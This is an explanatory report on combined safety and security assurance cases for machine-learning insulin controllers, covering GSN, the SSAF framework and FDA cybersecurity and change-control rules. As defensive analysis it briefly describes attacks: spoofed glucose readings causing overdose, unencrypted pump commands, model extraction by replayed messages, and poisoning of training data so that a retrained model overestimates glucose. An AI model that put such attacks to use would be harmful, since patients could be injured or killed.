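# Combined safety and security assurance cases for machine-learning controllers in medical devices

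## Machine-learning controllers, hazards and assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case argues that the system is acceptably safe, and a security case argues that it is acceptably secure against deliberate attack. Co-assurance means arguing the two together, or separately with explicit links between them. It is especially important for medical devices with a machine-learning controller, the part of a device that sets or recommends treatment using a trained model. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting many internal values to example data. In neural networks, the most common kind, even the developers usually cannot explain an output by reading those values.

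Researchers have studied such devices most fully in diabetes care, where the treatment is insulin and a wrong dose in either direction does harm.

### The insulin control loop

The hormone insulin lets tissues take glucose out of the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make too little of it to survive, so they must take it for life, in doses that vary with food, exercise, illness and stress. Automated insulin delivery, also called an artificial pancreas, takes over part of the daily dose calculation by connecting a worn glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump in a loop.

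The loop begins with a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that reports glucose every one to five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag behind blood glucose, most noticeably after a meal or during exercise. The algorithm uses recent readings and insulin doses to forecast glucose, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026). It calculates a dose from the forecast. The pump delivers that dose under the skin, either by changing the steady background (basal) rate or by adding small extra amounts, often every five minutes. Later readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats.

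Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, 2026). If a pump gives too much at midnight, the excess is still lowering glucose at two in the morning, and an insulin-only system can respond only by withholding further doses. Because of these delays, most systems are "hybrid", meaning that the user still has to enter meals.

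Commercial systems use three conventional kinds of algorithm to set insulin doses. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds up three quantities, each multiplied by a tuned constant: the present gap between glucose and its target, the accumulated past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food to forecast the effects of possible doses, then picks the dose that keeps forecast glucose closest to target. Fuzzy logic encodes clinicians' rules of thumb. The choice of algorithm affects patients' glucose control. In one randomised crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, participants' glucose was in range (between 70 and 180 mg/dL) 74.4% of the time under personalised MPC and 63.7% under PID.

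Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose. The brain depends on a steady supply of glucose, so a severe episode can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, and can kill within hours, especially if it starts during sleep. Too little insulin causes hyperglycaemia, or high blood glucose, which damages small blood vessels over years. *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* cites a 1993 trial in which intensive insulin therapy reduced this damage, but such therapy also carries a higher risk of hypoglycaemia. A severe lack of insulin also causes acids to build up in the blood. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, can become fatal over hours to days.

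A controller cannot be made safe just by having it give less insulin. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, state that the device should not make severe hypoglycaemia, severe hyperglycaemia or ketoacidosis more frequent. Refusing automation also means forgoing better glucose control. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials, with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised time in range by almost 12 percentage points.

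### Three places for a trained model

A trained model can predict a physiological value, such as glucose half an hour from now, and pass it to a conventional algorithm that calculates the dose. It can instead choose the dose itself, or advise a person who decides.

Even a model that only makes predictions can affect insulin dosing. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a neural network that detects meals the user has not announced and estimates their carbohydrate content, so that the system can recommend a dose. It detected 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6% of its detections were false. About one detection in six could therefore lead to insulin for food that nobody ate, unless a later step limits the dose. Other products give their predictions directly to the user. The Guardian Connect monitor, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2018, uses AI to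 predict hypoglycaemia an hour ahead, according to *AI-based diabetes care*, and *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* reports that some commercial sensors now give two-hour forecasts. A wrong prediction from these products can give the patient a false alarm or false reassurance.

When the model sets the dose, its errors reach the pump without passing through a separate calculation. This is still experimental for insulin, although a neural-network controller closely matched a model predictive controller in a pilot trial.

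Putting a human between a system's advice and the patient protects the patient less than it seems to. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor makes the final decision, but this provides no check if the doctor accepts the advice blindly, and the system adds little if the doctor works out an independent answer each time. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody can assure such a system in isolation, because the assurance must also cover the doctor.

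### What is on the market in late 2026

Galeano and colleagues list CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ as model predictive control (MPC) systems, MiniMed 780G as a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) system and MD-Logic as fuzzy logic. The iLet Bionic Pancreas differs from these systems. In clearing it, FDA (2023) described an adaptive algorithm that starts from body weight alone, sets all background, correction and meal doses, and "learns over time" how much insulin the user needs. Users announce a meal as small, medium or large instead of counting carbohydrates.

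Several of this year's clearances were for new hardware that uses existing algorithms. In March, MiniMed, until recently Medtronic's diabetes division, gained clearance for the Flex, a smaller pump that uses the 780G's dosing algorithms, according to Fierce Biotech's *MiniMed claims FDA clearance for small, screen-free insulin pump*. In November, MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of a tubeless pump, the Fit, which it expects to launch in spring 2027 with its established SmartGuard automation.

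The iLet's manufacturer has gone further and replaced the dosing algorithm with a new one, 3D Intelligence. In October Beta Bionics (2026) disclosed that it had withdrawn its application for the new algorithm after discussions with FDA and would refile with additional validation data from a simulator. *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (RTTNews, 2026) reported on 3 December that the agency had cleared it and that a first launch was due by the end of the year. Beta Bionics also planned a pivotal trial of an algorithm that needs no meal announcements.

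Advisory products have begun to give recommendations directly to patients. *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (DreaMed Diabetes, 2026) announced an app that recommends insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes who use injections. No clinician has to approve each change, so only the patient is left to catch a bad recommendation before injecting the dose.

Sources differ on whether closed-loop insulin controllers count as machine learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues use the term for systems that learn from data, such as neural networks, and treat these as the field's newest direction, with safety validation still to come. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* likewise lists AI-based dose adjustment separately from closed-loop pumps. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Wearable Sensing Technologies* describes closed-loop pumps as AI-driven devices that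 use machine learning and deep learning, but names MPC, PID and fuzzy logic as their foundation. In that paper, these terms cover almost any algorithm that adjusts insulin automatically.

Official definitions do not settle which controllers count as AI. *AI-Enabled Medical Devices Here To Stay?*, by the law firm Baker Sterchi Cowden & Rice, quotes a definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and a PID controller arguably meets it. FDA's public list of AI devices does not work as a test either. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, staff compile the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it is not comprehensive. A manufacturer that avoids those terms may not appear. An early version, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled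 Medical Devices*, included two diabetes products, the insulin-dose adviser d-Nav and the WellDoc BlueStar app.

The narrower meaning is more useful for assurance because it picks out controllers whose behaviour a reviewer cannot check by reading the rule that produced the dose. By that definition most commercial pumps are conventional, but the boundary is blurred. Galeano and colleagues list personalised self-learning among the features on sale, and FDA does not call the iLet's learning algorithm machine learning in its description of the device. Whatever it is called, such adaptation raises a separate difficulty, because the device a patient wears after six months may dose differently from the one the manufacturer tested.

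### One overdose, two kinds of cause

A hazard is a state of the device or the treatment that can lead to patient harm. If an insulin pump delivers far more insulin overnight than its wearer needs, the overdose is a hazard. The harm is the injury that may follow, in this case severe hypoglycaemia and possibly death. A hazard can occur without harm, since the wearer may wake to an alarm, eat something sugary and suffer no injury.

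A software fault could cause this overdose. For example, the program could lose its record of the insulin given with dinner, calculate as though none were active, and dose again. An attacker could also cause it by feeding the controller falsely high glucose readings. A possible deliberate act like this is a threat, and the weakness it exploits is a vulnerability. Here, the vulnerability could be that the controller accepts readings without confirming that they come from the wearer's sensor.

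The vulnerability can also cause harm without an attacker, since the same controller might pick up a neighbour's sensor by accident. False high readings are dangerous whatever their origin. Blauw and colleagues identify large sensor overestimates as a cause of hypoglycaemia even when no attack is involved.

Under the international standard ISO 14971, device makers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control those risks, and monitor whether the controls work. US law adds security duties for internet-capable "cyber devices", a category that will include many AI-enabled devices, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Habli and colleagues observe that developers of trained models measure technical properties, such as how well a model performs on new data, but often do not trace how a weakness in those properties could affect the patient.

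### How an assurance case is put together

Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare an assurance case to a trial. A jury would have reasonable doubts about an argument without evidence, and would struggle to see how fingerprints and DNA results bore on the defendant without an explanation. Their example, for a hospital infusion pump, uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that Tim Kelly and his colleagues developed at the University of York.

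A small GSN fragment for the overdose might have five nodes:

- Goal (a rectangle): "The controller does not command an insulin overdose." A goal is a claim, so it must be a statement that is true or false.
- Context (a rounded rectangle beside the goal): adults with type 1 diabetes, at home, with a named sensor and pump, and a definition of "overdose" in units of insulin.
- Strategy (a parallelogram below the goal): argue separately over each cause of overdose in the hazard analysis.
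- Sub-goal (a rectangle below the strategy): "A falsely high glucose reading does not lead to a dose above the safe limit."
- Evidence (a circle at the bottom): results of simulated nights in which the test team raised the readings by stated amounts.

Arrows run down from the goal to the evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. For example, the strategy depends on the hazard analysis listing every cause, so a critic can ask whether that list is complete. A full case needs a sub-goal for each cause on the list, and a small diamond under a sub-goal marks it as unfinished. The context matters as much, because evidence about adults does not support a claim about a six-year-old.

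A test report would supply only the evidence at the bottom of an assurance case. Weinstock and Goodenough give the example of a requirement that a pump's alarms start at least 10 and at most 15 minutes before its battery runs out. Tests can confirm the timing if they cover both old and new batteries and a range of electrical loads. An analysis of the algorithm that estimates remaining charge would add support. But even perfect results would not show whether 10 minutes is long enough for someone to respond, or whether anyone will hear the alarm. Those questions concern the hazard, loss of power during treatment, which the requirement does not mention.

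Average error can be similarly misleading for glucose sensors. Blauw and colleagues consider an average error of around 12% acceptable for closed-loop control, but warn that occasional large errors are a safety problem. A report that gave only the average could look excellent but provide little information about the risk of overdose.

Assurance cases are even harder to make for trained models. Habli and colleagues point out that developers cannot fully specify what such a system should do in every clinical situation, and that using the system changes its setting, which can invalidate the case's assumptions. They argue that the case's owners should keep revising it after the device enters use.

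### Why attacks do not fit the arithmetic of accidents

Safety engineers can often attach rates to accidental faults. If a hypothetical sensor reads falsely and dangerously high on one patient-day in 1,000, and an independent check misses one such reading in 100, an undetected false reading should occur about once in 100,000 patient-days. Software does not wear out like a physical part, but a software fault shows up only when certain inputs arise, and testing can estimate how often ordinary use produces those inputs.

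The probability of a faulty reading cannot simply be multiplied by the probability that the check misses it when an attacker chooses the readings. Someone who knows how the check works will send only readings that pass it, so the check's record against random faults no longer predicts how often it will fail. The attacker can also wait until the wearer is asleep, try again after a failure, or use one discovery against every device that runs the same software. A trained model gives the attacker more opportunities, because it may behave well on all the data its developers collected and badly on inputs that would almost never arise by chance but that an attacker can search for. Years of fault-free operation are therefore good evidence about accidents, but much weaker evidence about whether the device would withstand its first attack.

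## An insulin pump with linked safety and security arguments

Safety engineers and security engineers have traditionally worked separately, even on devices where a fault and an attack can cause the same overdose. Johnson and Kelly (2019) point out in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that conflicts between safety and security requirements are then discovered late, when changing the design costs more. Under their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), developed at the University of York, the two teams stay separate but exchange information throughout the device's life.

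In the doctoral thesis *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson (2020) applied the framework to an insulin pump. The pump contains no trained model. Its controller uses data the patient enters, such as details of the last meal, to drive a motor that delivers insulin. An assurance case for a device with a machine-learning controller would need the same connections between attacks and overdoses, as well as others for the model and its training data.

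### Independent co-assurance

In Johnson and Kelly's approach, independent co-assurance, the safety and security teams each keep their own methods, documents and argument, and exchange specified information at agreed synchronisation points. For a pump, one point might come just before the safety team completes its hazard analysis. The security team would hand over every known vulnerability that could let an outsider command a dose, and would receive a list of the functions that must keep working during an attack.

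Johnson and Kelly do not try to merge safety and security because the two disciplines differ on basic matters. Safety engineers value openness, attribute accidents to random and unintentional failures, and assume that the operator means well. Security engineers assume an intelligent opponent and accept hiding information as a legitimate defence. Even sharing the safety argument is contentious, because a certifier needs it to be transparent but an attacker could use it to find the system's weak points. There is also a practical obstacle, since security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and may not have enough people to attend every joint meeting.

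Separate teams still need to take account of each other's work. Johnson firmly rejects the idea that running both processes well is enough to handle the risks that pass between them. She compares the extra job of handling these risks to that of a systems integrator, who manages the interfaces between components that different people have built.

### The five steps

The technical half of SSAF has five steps. Johnson worked through them using hazard lists, fault trees and security analyses that other researchers had published, partly to test whether the framework could work with documents from separate teams.

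The safety and security teams start by agreeing on shared goals, a shared vocabulary and synchronisation points. Johnson took the vocabulary from the safety standard ISO 14971 and from AAMI TIR57, a report on managing the security risks of medical devices. The shared dictionary can give a term two definitions, provided that it explains how they relate. For example, the likelihood of a failure might come from the service records of similar pumps, while likelihood in security is an analyst's subjective estimate of the chance that someone will attempt an attack and that it will do damage. TIR57 sets out three synchronisation points, which Johnson treats as the minimum for certification. She suggests adding others, for example where a security control could contribute to a hazard or a safety requirement could create a vulnerability.

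Each team then models its own process, listing its planned analyses and the information each one needs. The two processes are similar for medical devices because the security process in TIR57 is based on the safety process in ISO 14971. However, the security team also assigns a value to each asset and spends more effort on procedures for when the pump is in use. Modelling the process can reveal missing information. For example, one common safety analysis starts from a full list of the device's functions, but a team that develops its software in short cycles will not have that list at the start. The safety team should record the gap, then either fill it later or argue that it is acceptable.

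In the third step, each team models its argument. Johnson's safety argument for the pump has five levels of claims and addresses the hazards one by one. One of its lowest-level claims is that the designers have adequately mitigated "commanded excess infusion", in which the pump carries out a command to give more insulin than the user intended. The evidence is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

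For security, the study has only an attack-defence tree, which works backwards from an attacker's goal and includes the defences along each route. Johnson notes that security practitioners rarely write assurance cases, so their argument may exist only in their heads. A safety reviewer can match a new problem to the written claim it undermines, but a security reviewer has no written claim to check.

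Linking the two sets of documents is the fourth step, and Johnson considers it the core of the method. An analyst links the event "malicious issuing of commands" in the pump's fault tree to the matching attack in the attack-defence tree. Suppose the pump's defence against commands sent by wire is that outsiders cannot physically reach the connection. If someone finds a way around this, the attack becomes possible, and so do the matching event in the fault tree and the overdose above it. The fault tree then no longer supports the claim about excess infusion. A safety engineer can follow this chain without understanding how the attack works.

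Johnson illustrates the last step, updating, with a real disclosure. In October 2016, researchers published three vulnerabilities in a commercial insulin pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. Its radio messages were unencrypted, the pairing between pump and remote control was weak, and the pump could not distinguish a new command from a copy of an old one. The lack of encryption and the weak pairing opened routes to a wireless command that bypassed defences in the attack-defence tree. That command is linked to the safety claim about excess infusion, which the team would have to reopen. The links do not determine whether the manufacturer should patch the pump, warn its users or recall it. Because Johnson applied the disclosure afterwards, and to a generic pump design, the example shows how to update the arguments but cannot show that doing so would have protected anyone.

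Such links could support the claim that the designers have mitigated all identified attack routes to hypoglycaemia from excess insulin, an example Johnson (2021) gives in *Rise of the Robots*, a talk on assuring robots and autonomous systems. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the routes already identified. It could have been true of the OneTouch Ping on the day before the disclosure, when the pump was just as vulnerable.

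Johnson expects a trained controller to add routes that are harder to trace. Her thesis describes an attacker who sends a controller many inputs to copy its model. This is theft of intellectual property and does not obviously affect safety, but if the attacker did it by replaying old messages to the pump, the pump could deliver too much insulin as a side effect. She says that indirect links like this are very difficult to analyse, and the pump study does not include one.

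### Interaction risks

An interaction risk arises in one discipline and increases risk in the other. A vulnerability that can lead to an overdose is an obvious example, but a safeguard can also create one. In Johnson's example, a firewall works as the security team intended but blocks a "stop" command that the safety team was relying on.

Johnson lists twelve patterns for such links, ten of which run from security to safety. Several established methods cover vulnerabilities that contribute to hazards, but she lists only "ad-hoc" analysis, such as an expert working in a spreadsheet, for security controls that conflict with safety requirements. She discourages text-based tools for this because the links are hard to keep up to date.

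To help teams find interaction risks, Johnson provides questions under eight headings: communication, failure behaviour, recovery, resources, detection, diversity, timing and trust. She tried them on a generic infusion pump, using a published hazard list and a threat list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She labelled each hazard and threat with the headings that applied, then linked those that shared a label. One threat was linked to five hazards. A real device could have far too many links to study closely, so she suggests starting with the most severe. She found three interaction risks that were not in the NIST guidance.

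A separate project examined a hospital infusion pump that used artificial intelligence for decision support and error checking. Joseph Anderson, an undergraduate intern, connected attack paths to the hazards in the pump's safety case, following SSAF only loosely. The thesis includes four of these paths, all of which can end in incorrect treatment. One starts with an attacker changing or corrupting the training data. Because the analysis concerned a system in a working intensive care unit, Johnson could publish only part of the results.

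| Starting point | Possible consequence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted messages and weak pairing | The pump delivers insulin that the user did not command | Insulin pump |
| Malware infection | Staff cannot retrieve patient histories, which often prevents treatment | Generic infusion pump |
| Accidentally misconfigured sensors | Hardware runs outside its normal conditions and an alarm fails | Generic infusion pump |
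| Low battery, rated a moderate hazard | An attacker targets the batteries of many connected pumps to disrupt care | Generic infusion pump |
| Altered training data | The patient receives incorrect treatment | Hospital pump with AI support |

The low-battery link runs from safety to security. The safety team may have accepted a modest standard for the battery because one flat battery is only a moderate hazard. They may need to reconsider that standard if an attacker could drain the batteries of every pump on a ward.

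Emergency access is a harder problem, because both teams have good reasons for what they want. Johnson mentions the general difficulty of adding identity checks to a safety procedure. In a hypothetical example, an insulin pump's manufacturer responds to a disclosure like the one in 2016 by making the pump accept commands only from a paired remote control with a PIN. This makes a remote overdose much harder. The wearer later falls unconscious from low glucose, and a paramedic wants to stop the insulin but has neither the PIN nor the remote. Pulling the pump's tube out of the skin would work, but only if the paramedic recognises the device and knows to do this.

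The teams could resolve much of this conflict by basing the authentication for each command on the harm it could cause. Increasing the dose risks an overdose, so it should need strong authentication. Stopping delivery could need only a button on the pump. An attacker could press it, and a long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, but they would have to touch the pump, and an alarm could alert the wearer. The teams would then record that anyone holding the pump can stop the insulin but nobody can increase it without authentication, a claim neither team would have written alone. They would also have to record the remaining risk that the wearer sleeps through the alarm.

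SSAF collects such claims in a co-assurance argument alongside the safety and security arguments. Its top claim is that the teams acceptably manage the interaction risks. Each risk has its own subclaim, with the link diagrams as evidence. "Manage" is deliberately modest, since a team can manage a risk without redesigning the pump. The argument also assumes that the list of interaction risks is sufficiently complete, which is hard to establish for the same reason that it is hard to establish that a hazard list is complete.

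### People, roles and organisations

The diagram might look just as convincing if the analyst who linked the pump's two trees knew little about security. The other half of SSAF, the Socio-Technical Model, covers the human and organisational reasons to trust or doubt the technical argument. Johnson groups these reasons under concepts, structure, people, process and technology, and has collected more than 100 claims that an organisation might need to support.

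She turns the most important of them into questions, such as who is responsible for risks that pass between safety and security, and whether anyone has to judge risks outside their own field. Some factors affect the argument directly, such as an analyst's competence, and others indirectly, such as a hiring policy that leaves no money for a security expert. Directors set the policy for cooperation and managers provide people and time, ideally before a project begins. The engineers then consider how confident they are in their work at each of the five technical steps. For a pump manufacturer, this could reveal that nobody has a procedure for checking whether a security patch affects the safety argument.

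Johnson tested this half of the framework on nuclear regulation instead of the pump. She compared the safety and security principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which together run to more than 100 pages. Under the safety principles, designers should ensure that safety and security measures do not compromise one another, but the security principles have no equivalent. Johnson also found it unclear what a site should do if its safety procedure required it to stop and its security procedure required it to continue. She both designed the categories and did the sorting, so another analyst might have reached different judgements.

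This half would matter even more with a trained controller. In her 2021 talk, Johnson placed two of the difficulties of autonomous infusion pumps outside the technical argument: greater demands on operators, who may suddenly have to take over, and the problem of understanding what the system is doing.

### Two rival structures

A manufacturer could have one team look for faults and attacks together instead of linking two analyses. The team could build a single tree that contains both, or use SAHARA, a structured brainstorming method in which safety and security specialists work through a shared set of prompts. It could also use STPA-Sec, which extends a safety method to cover attacks and analyses a device as a set of control loops.

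A merged analysis lets the specialists use the same terms and spot a conflict such as the emergency-access problem while they are still together. Nobody has to maintain links between separate documents. The disadvantages that Johnson and Kelly identify are mostly practical. Joint sessions take a lot of time and rely on everyone present being competent to do the task. It is also difficult to represent interdependent causes in trees that combine faults and attacks, and an attacker may well trigger several at once. Updating is a greater concern for a device already in use, because several major security patches can arrive in less time than it takes to repeat the analysis.

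This approach is closer to SSAF than it first appears, because Johnson's pump example also joins a fault tree to an attack tree. In Johnson's example, though, a different team owns each tree and can revise it without bringing everyone back together.

Security-informed safety is a more serious alternative. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, who helped develop it, start from the principle that a safety argument deserves little confidence if its authors have not considered security. They write their cases in claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), a notation with the same purpose as GSN. In CAE, a separate "argument" element explains why evidence or smaller claims support the claim above them.

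The top claim for a pump would still be about safety, for example that the device does not deliver a harmful overdose. The analyst would ask whether an attacker could make each supporting claim false. A claim that the pump responds only to its own remote might rest on tests showing that neighbouring remotes do not interfere with it. Those tests would not cover an attacker imitating the remote, so the analyst would have to add evidence about authentication or weaken the claim.

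Other industries already have guidance on addressing safety and security together. The University of York has published advice on PAS 11281, a British specification for vehicles. Under the specification, security concerns may change the system's boundaries, its stakeholders and the validity of the designers' safety assumptions. According to the advice, which includes a seven-step risk assessment, industry will probably find the specification challenging. *Security Informed Safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), offers general guidance, worked examples and guides to assurance cases.

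A single safety case keeps attention on harm to the patient and avoids the work of writing two overlapping arguments. However, it mainly considers how security problems affect safety. Stolen health records or a copied model may never affect a dose, so they need to be addressed elsewhere. The low-battery example could also be missed, because it begins with a safety decision that makes an attack more attractive. SSAF covers effects in both directions, but Johnson acknowledges that it adds work and documents, still needs some people who understand both disciplines, and cannot represent a vulnerability that nobody has discovered.

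The two approaches can be combined. Johnson allows the co-assurance argument to cover only the risks that security creates for safety, which makes the argument similar to security-informed safety. A small company with one pump and a few engineers may do best with a single safety case. Linked arguments are more useful to a manufacturer whose security group issues frequent patches, because the safety team can follow the links to the claims it needs to re-examine.

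### The evidence so far and the 2025 guidance

Johnson did not test SSAF on a full-scale industrial project because that was beyond the scope of a doctorate. From a partial evaluation using case studies, Johnson concluded that the framework had "some utility" for modelling the relationships between safety and security and for finding organisational gaps. The small studies showed that people could carry out the technical process, and Anderson's work showed that someone other than the framework's inventor could use some of its ideas. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) also linked requirements from a general safety standard to those from a general security standard, but did not apply the framework to a device.

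No one knows how many interaction risks the method misses. Johnson says that measuring this would take more empirical studies, and she acknowledges that her background in safety influenced the framework. Finding three additional risks for the generic infusion pump is encouraging, but she found them herself and compared them only with a published list. A fairer test would give the same pump to a merged team and to two linked teams, then compare what they found and how long they took. The pump studies did not attempt this, so they are not evidence that SSAF makes pumps safer than rival methods do.

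The framework has nevertheless moved into professional guidance. In March 2025 a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based association for safety engineers, published *Security Informed Safety*, which uses SSAF to structure a co-assurance case. It builds on a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which sets out principles for safety and cyber security. The working group complained that engineers had principles and industry-specific standards but little help constructing the combined argument. The new guidance covers the device from concept to disposal and explains how to time safety and security work so that each informs the other.

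The guidance does not settle how to weigh safety risks against security risks. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, in mid-2025 the group was still developing advice on evaluating risk and on trade-offs between safety and security, and had paused its work on shared terminology. A manufacturer facing the emergency-access problem can therefore use the guidance to plan when its teams should meet, but will have to decide for itself how much protection against attack to give up for a stop button that anyone can press.

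## What regulators ask for and how one manufacturer built a security case

Regulators also leave these trade-offs to the manufacturer. They ask it to analyse safety and security, show how the two analyses connect, and keep both current after the device goes on sale. In the United States, these requests appear in a statute, several guidance documents and a list of recognised standards.

### What a manufacturer files in the United States

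Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. FDA interprets "can connect" broadly in its guidance on the law, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). A Bluetooth radio is enough, and so is a USB port that only a service technician uses. An insulin pump that receives glucose readings by Bluetooth therefore falls under the law even if it never goes online.

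Anyone applying to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after sale, and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device. The applicant must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure. The law requires manufacturers to patch known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but not critical on a regular cycle whose length they can justify, and to patch critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

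The guidance is advice, and a manufacturer can meet the law in another way. The current version dates from 3 February 2026, but little of it is new. FDA issued it through a procedure for minor changes and clarifications (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026). The revision mainly replaced references to the old quality-system rules with references to the new ones, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026).

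FDA's position on whether to combine safety and security is close to Johnson's. It recommends separate safety and security risk assessments, because the possible harms and the ways of estimating risk differ. Each team should check that its safeguards do not create new risks for the other. The submission should contain a threat model, a cybersecurity risk assessment, the bill of materials and test results, with references that let a reviewer trace a threat from one document to the next. It should also describe the method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment. That method serves the same purpose as the links between Johnson's two trees, but FDA leaves its form to the manufacturer.

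The amount of paperwork depends on the security risk. In FDA's example, a thermometer that connects to nothing needs few security controls, but the same thermometer in a safety-critical control loop needs much more work. A CGM that feeds an insulin controller is part of such a loop. FDA says proof of a message's origin is especially important on the link between a CGM and an automated pump, since false data could injure the patient. It also warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that reveal accidental corruption of a message. Anyone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new code to match.

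Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, FDA suggests also requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch. This would work for a large mealtime dose but not for a closed-loop controller that adjusts insulin every five minutes while the wearer sleeps. Authenticated messages and dose limits have to protect those adjustments instead.

FDA asks for an assurance case most plainly in its infusion pump guidance, which has recommended since 2014 that manufacturers submit a safety case. An insulin pump manufacturer may therefore file a safety case and a security report written by different people with different structures, and FDA does not ask it to merge them. The guidance was written before FDA began authorising some insulin-dosing algorithms as devices separate from the pumps they control. A manufacturer of such an algorithm would still do well to write a safety case, since the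 algorithm decides the dose.

Weak security can keep a device off the market. FDA describes an application for software that sounds alarms at a hospital nursing station. If the software lacked the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat, and the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product the application relied on.

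### One vulnerability, two assessments

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Security assessors keep severity but replace probability with exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a vulnerability. FDA explains that neither past incidents nor modelling can show how likely a cybersecurity incident is.

The two methods can be compared on the vulnerability from the start of this report, a controller that accepts glucose readings without confirming that they come from the wearer's own sensor. The numbers that follow are invented.

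Consider the accident first. The controller picks up a neighbour's sensor, whose readings are plausible but too high, on one patient-day in 100,000. One such mix-up in 20 leads to severe hypoglycaemia. The probability of harm is then

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000 per patient-day.

With 50,000 users, this comes to about nine severe episodes a year. The safety team compares that figure with the limit it set in advance for harm this severe and would probably decide to redesign the link.

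To send the false readings, an attacker would have to be within radio range but would need no password, because the controller does not require one. A published description of the radio messages would spare them most of the technical work. The security team therefore rates exploitability as high. Under FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use, whether a risk is controlled depends on its exploitability and the severity of the harm. Because this attack is easy and could be fatal, the risk is uncontrolled and the law's faster patching duty applies.

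| | Accidental mix-up | Deliberate false readings |
|---|---|---|
| What the team estimates | How often it will happen | How much access, skill and equipment it takes |
| Main evidence | Service records, radio tests, simulation | Threat model, attempts by hired testers to break in |
| Severity | Severe hypoglycaemia, possibly death | Severe hypoglycaemia, possibly death |
| Result | One harmful event in 2,000,000 patient-days | High exploitability, uncontrolled risk |
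| Effect of authenticating the sensor | Mix-ups become very rare | The attack becomes much harder |

The difficult step is entering the result for the attack in the safety file, which requires a probability. No data would support converting "low exploitability" into a number such as "one in a million". The factor of one in 20 does not apply either, because it describes mix-ups at random times and an attacker chooses the moment. It is more honest to record the attack as a cause of overdose, describe its exploitability in words, and state which safeguards must work for the safety claim to hold.

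Before a device goes on sale, FDA allows the manufacturer either to assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or to justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. The second option is demanding because attacks usually get easier over time. If a hired tester exploits a vulnerability today, FDA expects real attackers to become more capable of exploiting it in later years.

Authenticating the sensor also creates a new hazard for the safety team to assess. If authentication fails after the wearer changes sensors, the loop may stop and glucose may rise overnight. FDA asks manufacturers to consider how the device should respond to such a failure. Authentication also does not ensure that a reading is correct, since a faulty sensor with valid credentials can still send a wrong value.

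### Changing a model after approval

Manufacturers often want to retrain their models on new data. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve specified changes in advance. Congress gave the agency this power in the same 2022 law that created section 524B.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. A manufacturer might propose to retrain a glucose-predicting model once a year and release the new version only if dangerous overestimates became no more common in any age group. If the new model fails that test, the plan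 does not cover its release.

Under this arrangement, safety depends heavily on the protocol, because FDA may not review the retrained model before patients use it. Suppose someone has altered a few hundred records in the new training data so that the model overestimates glucose in one unusual situation. The average error could still improve, and a protocol that tested only for accuracy would let the update through. Also checking where the records came from and testing rare, high-risk situations would make the protocol more likely to stop it.

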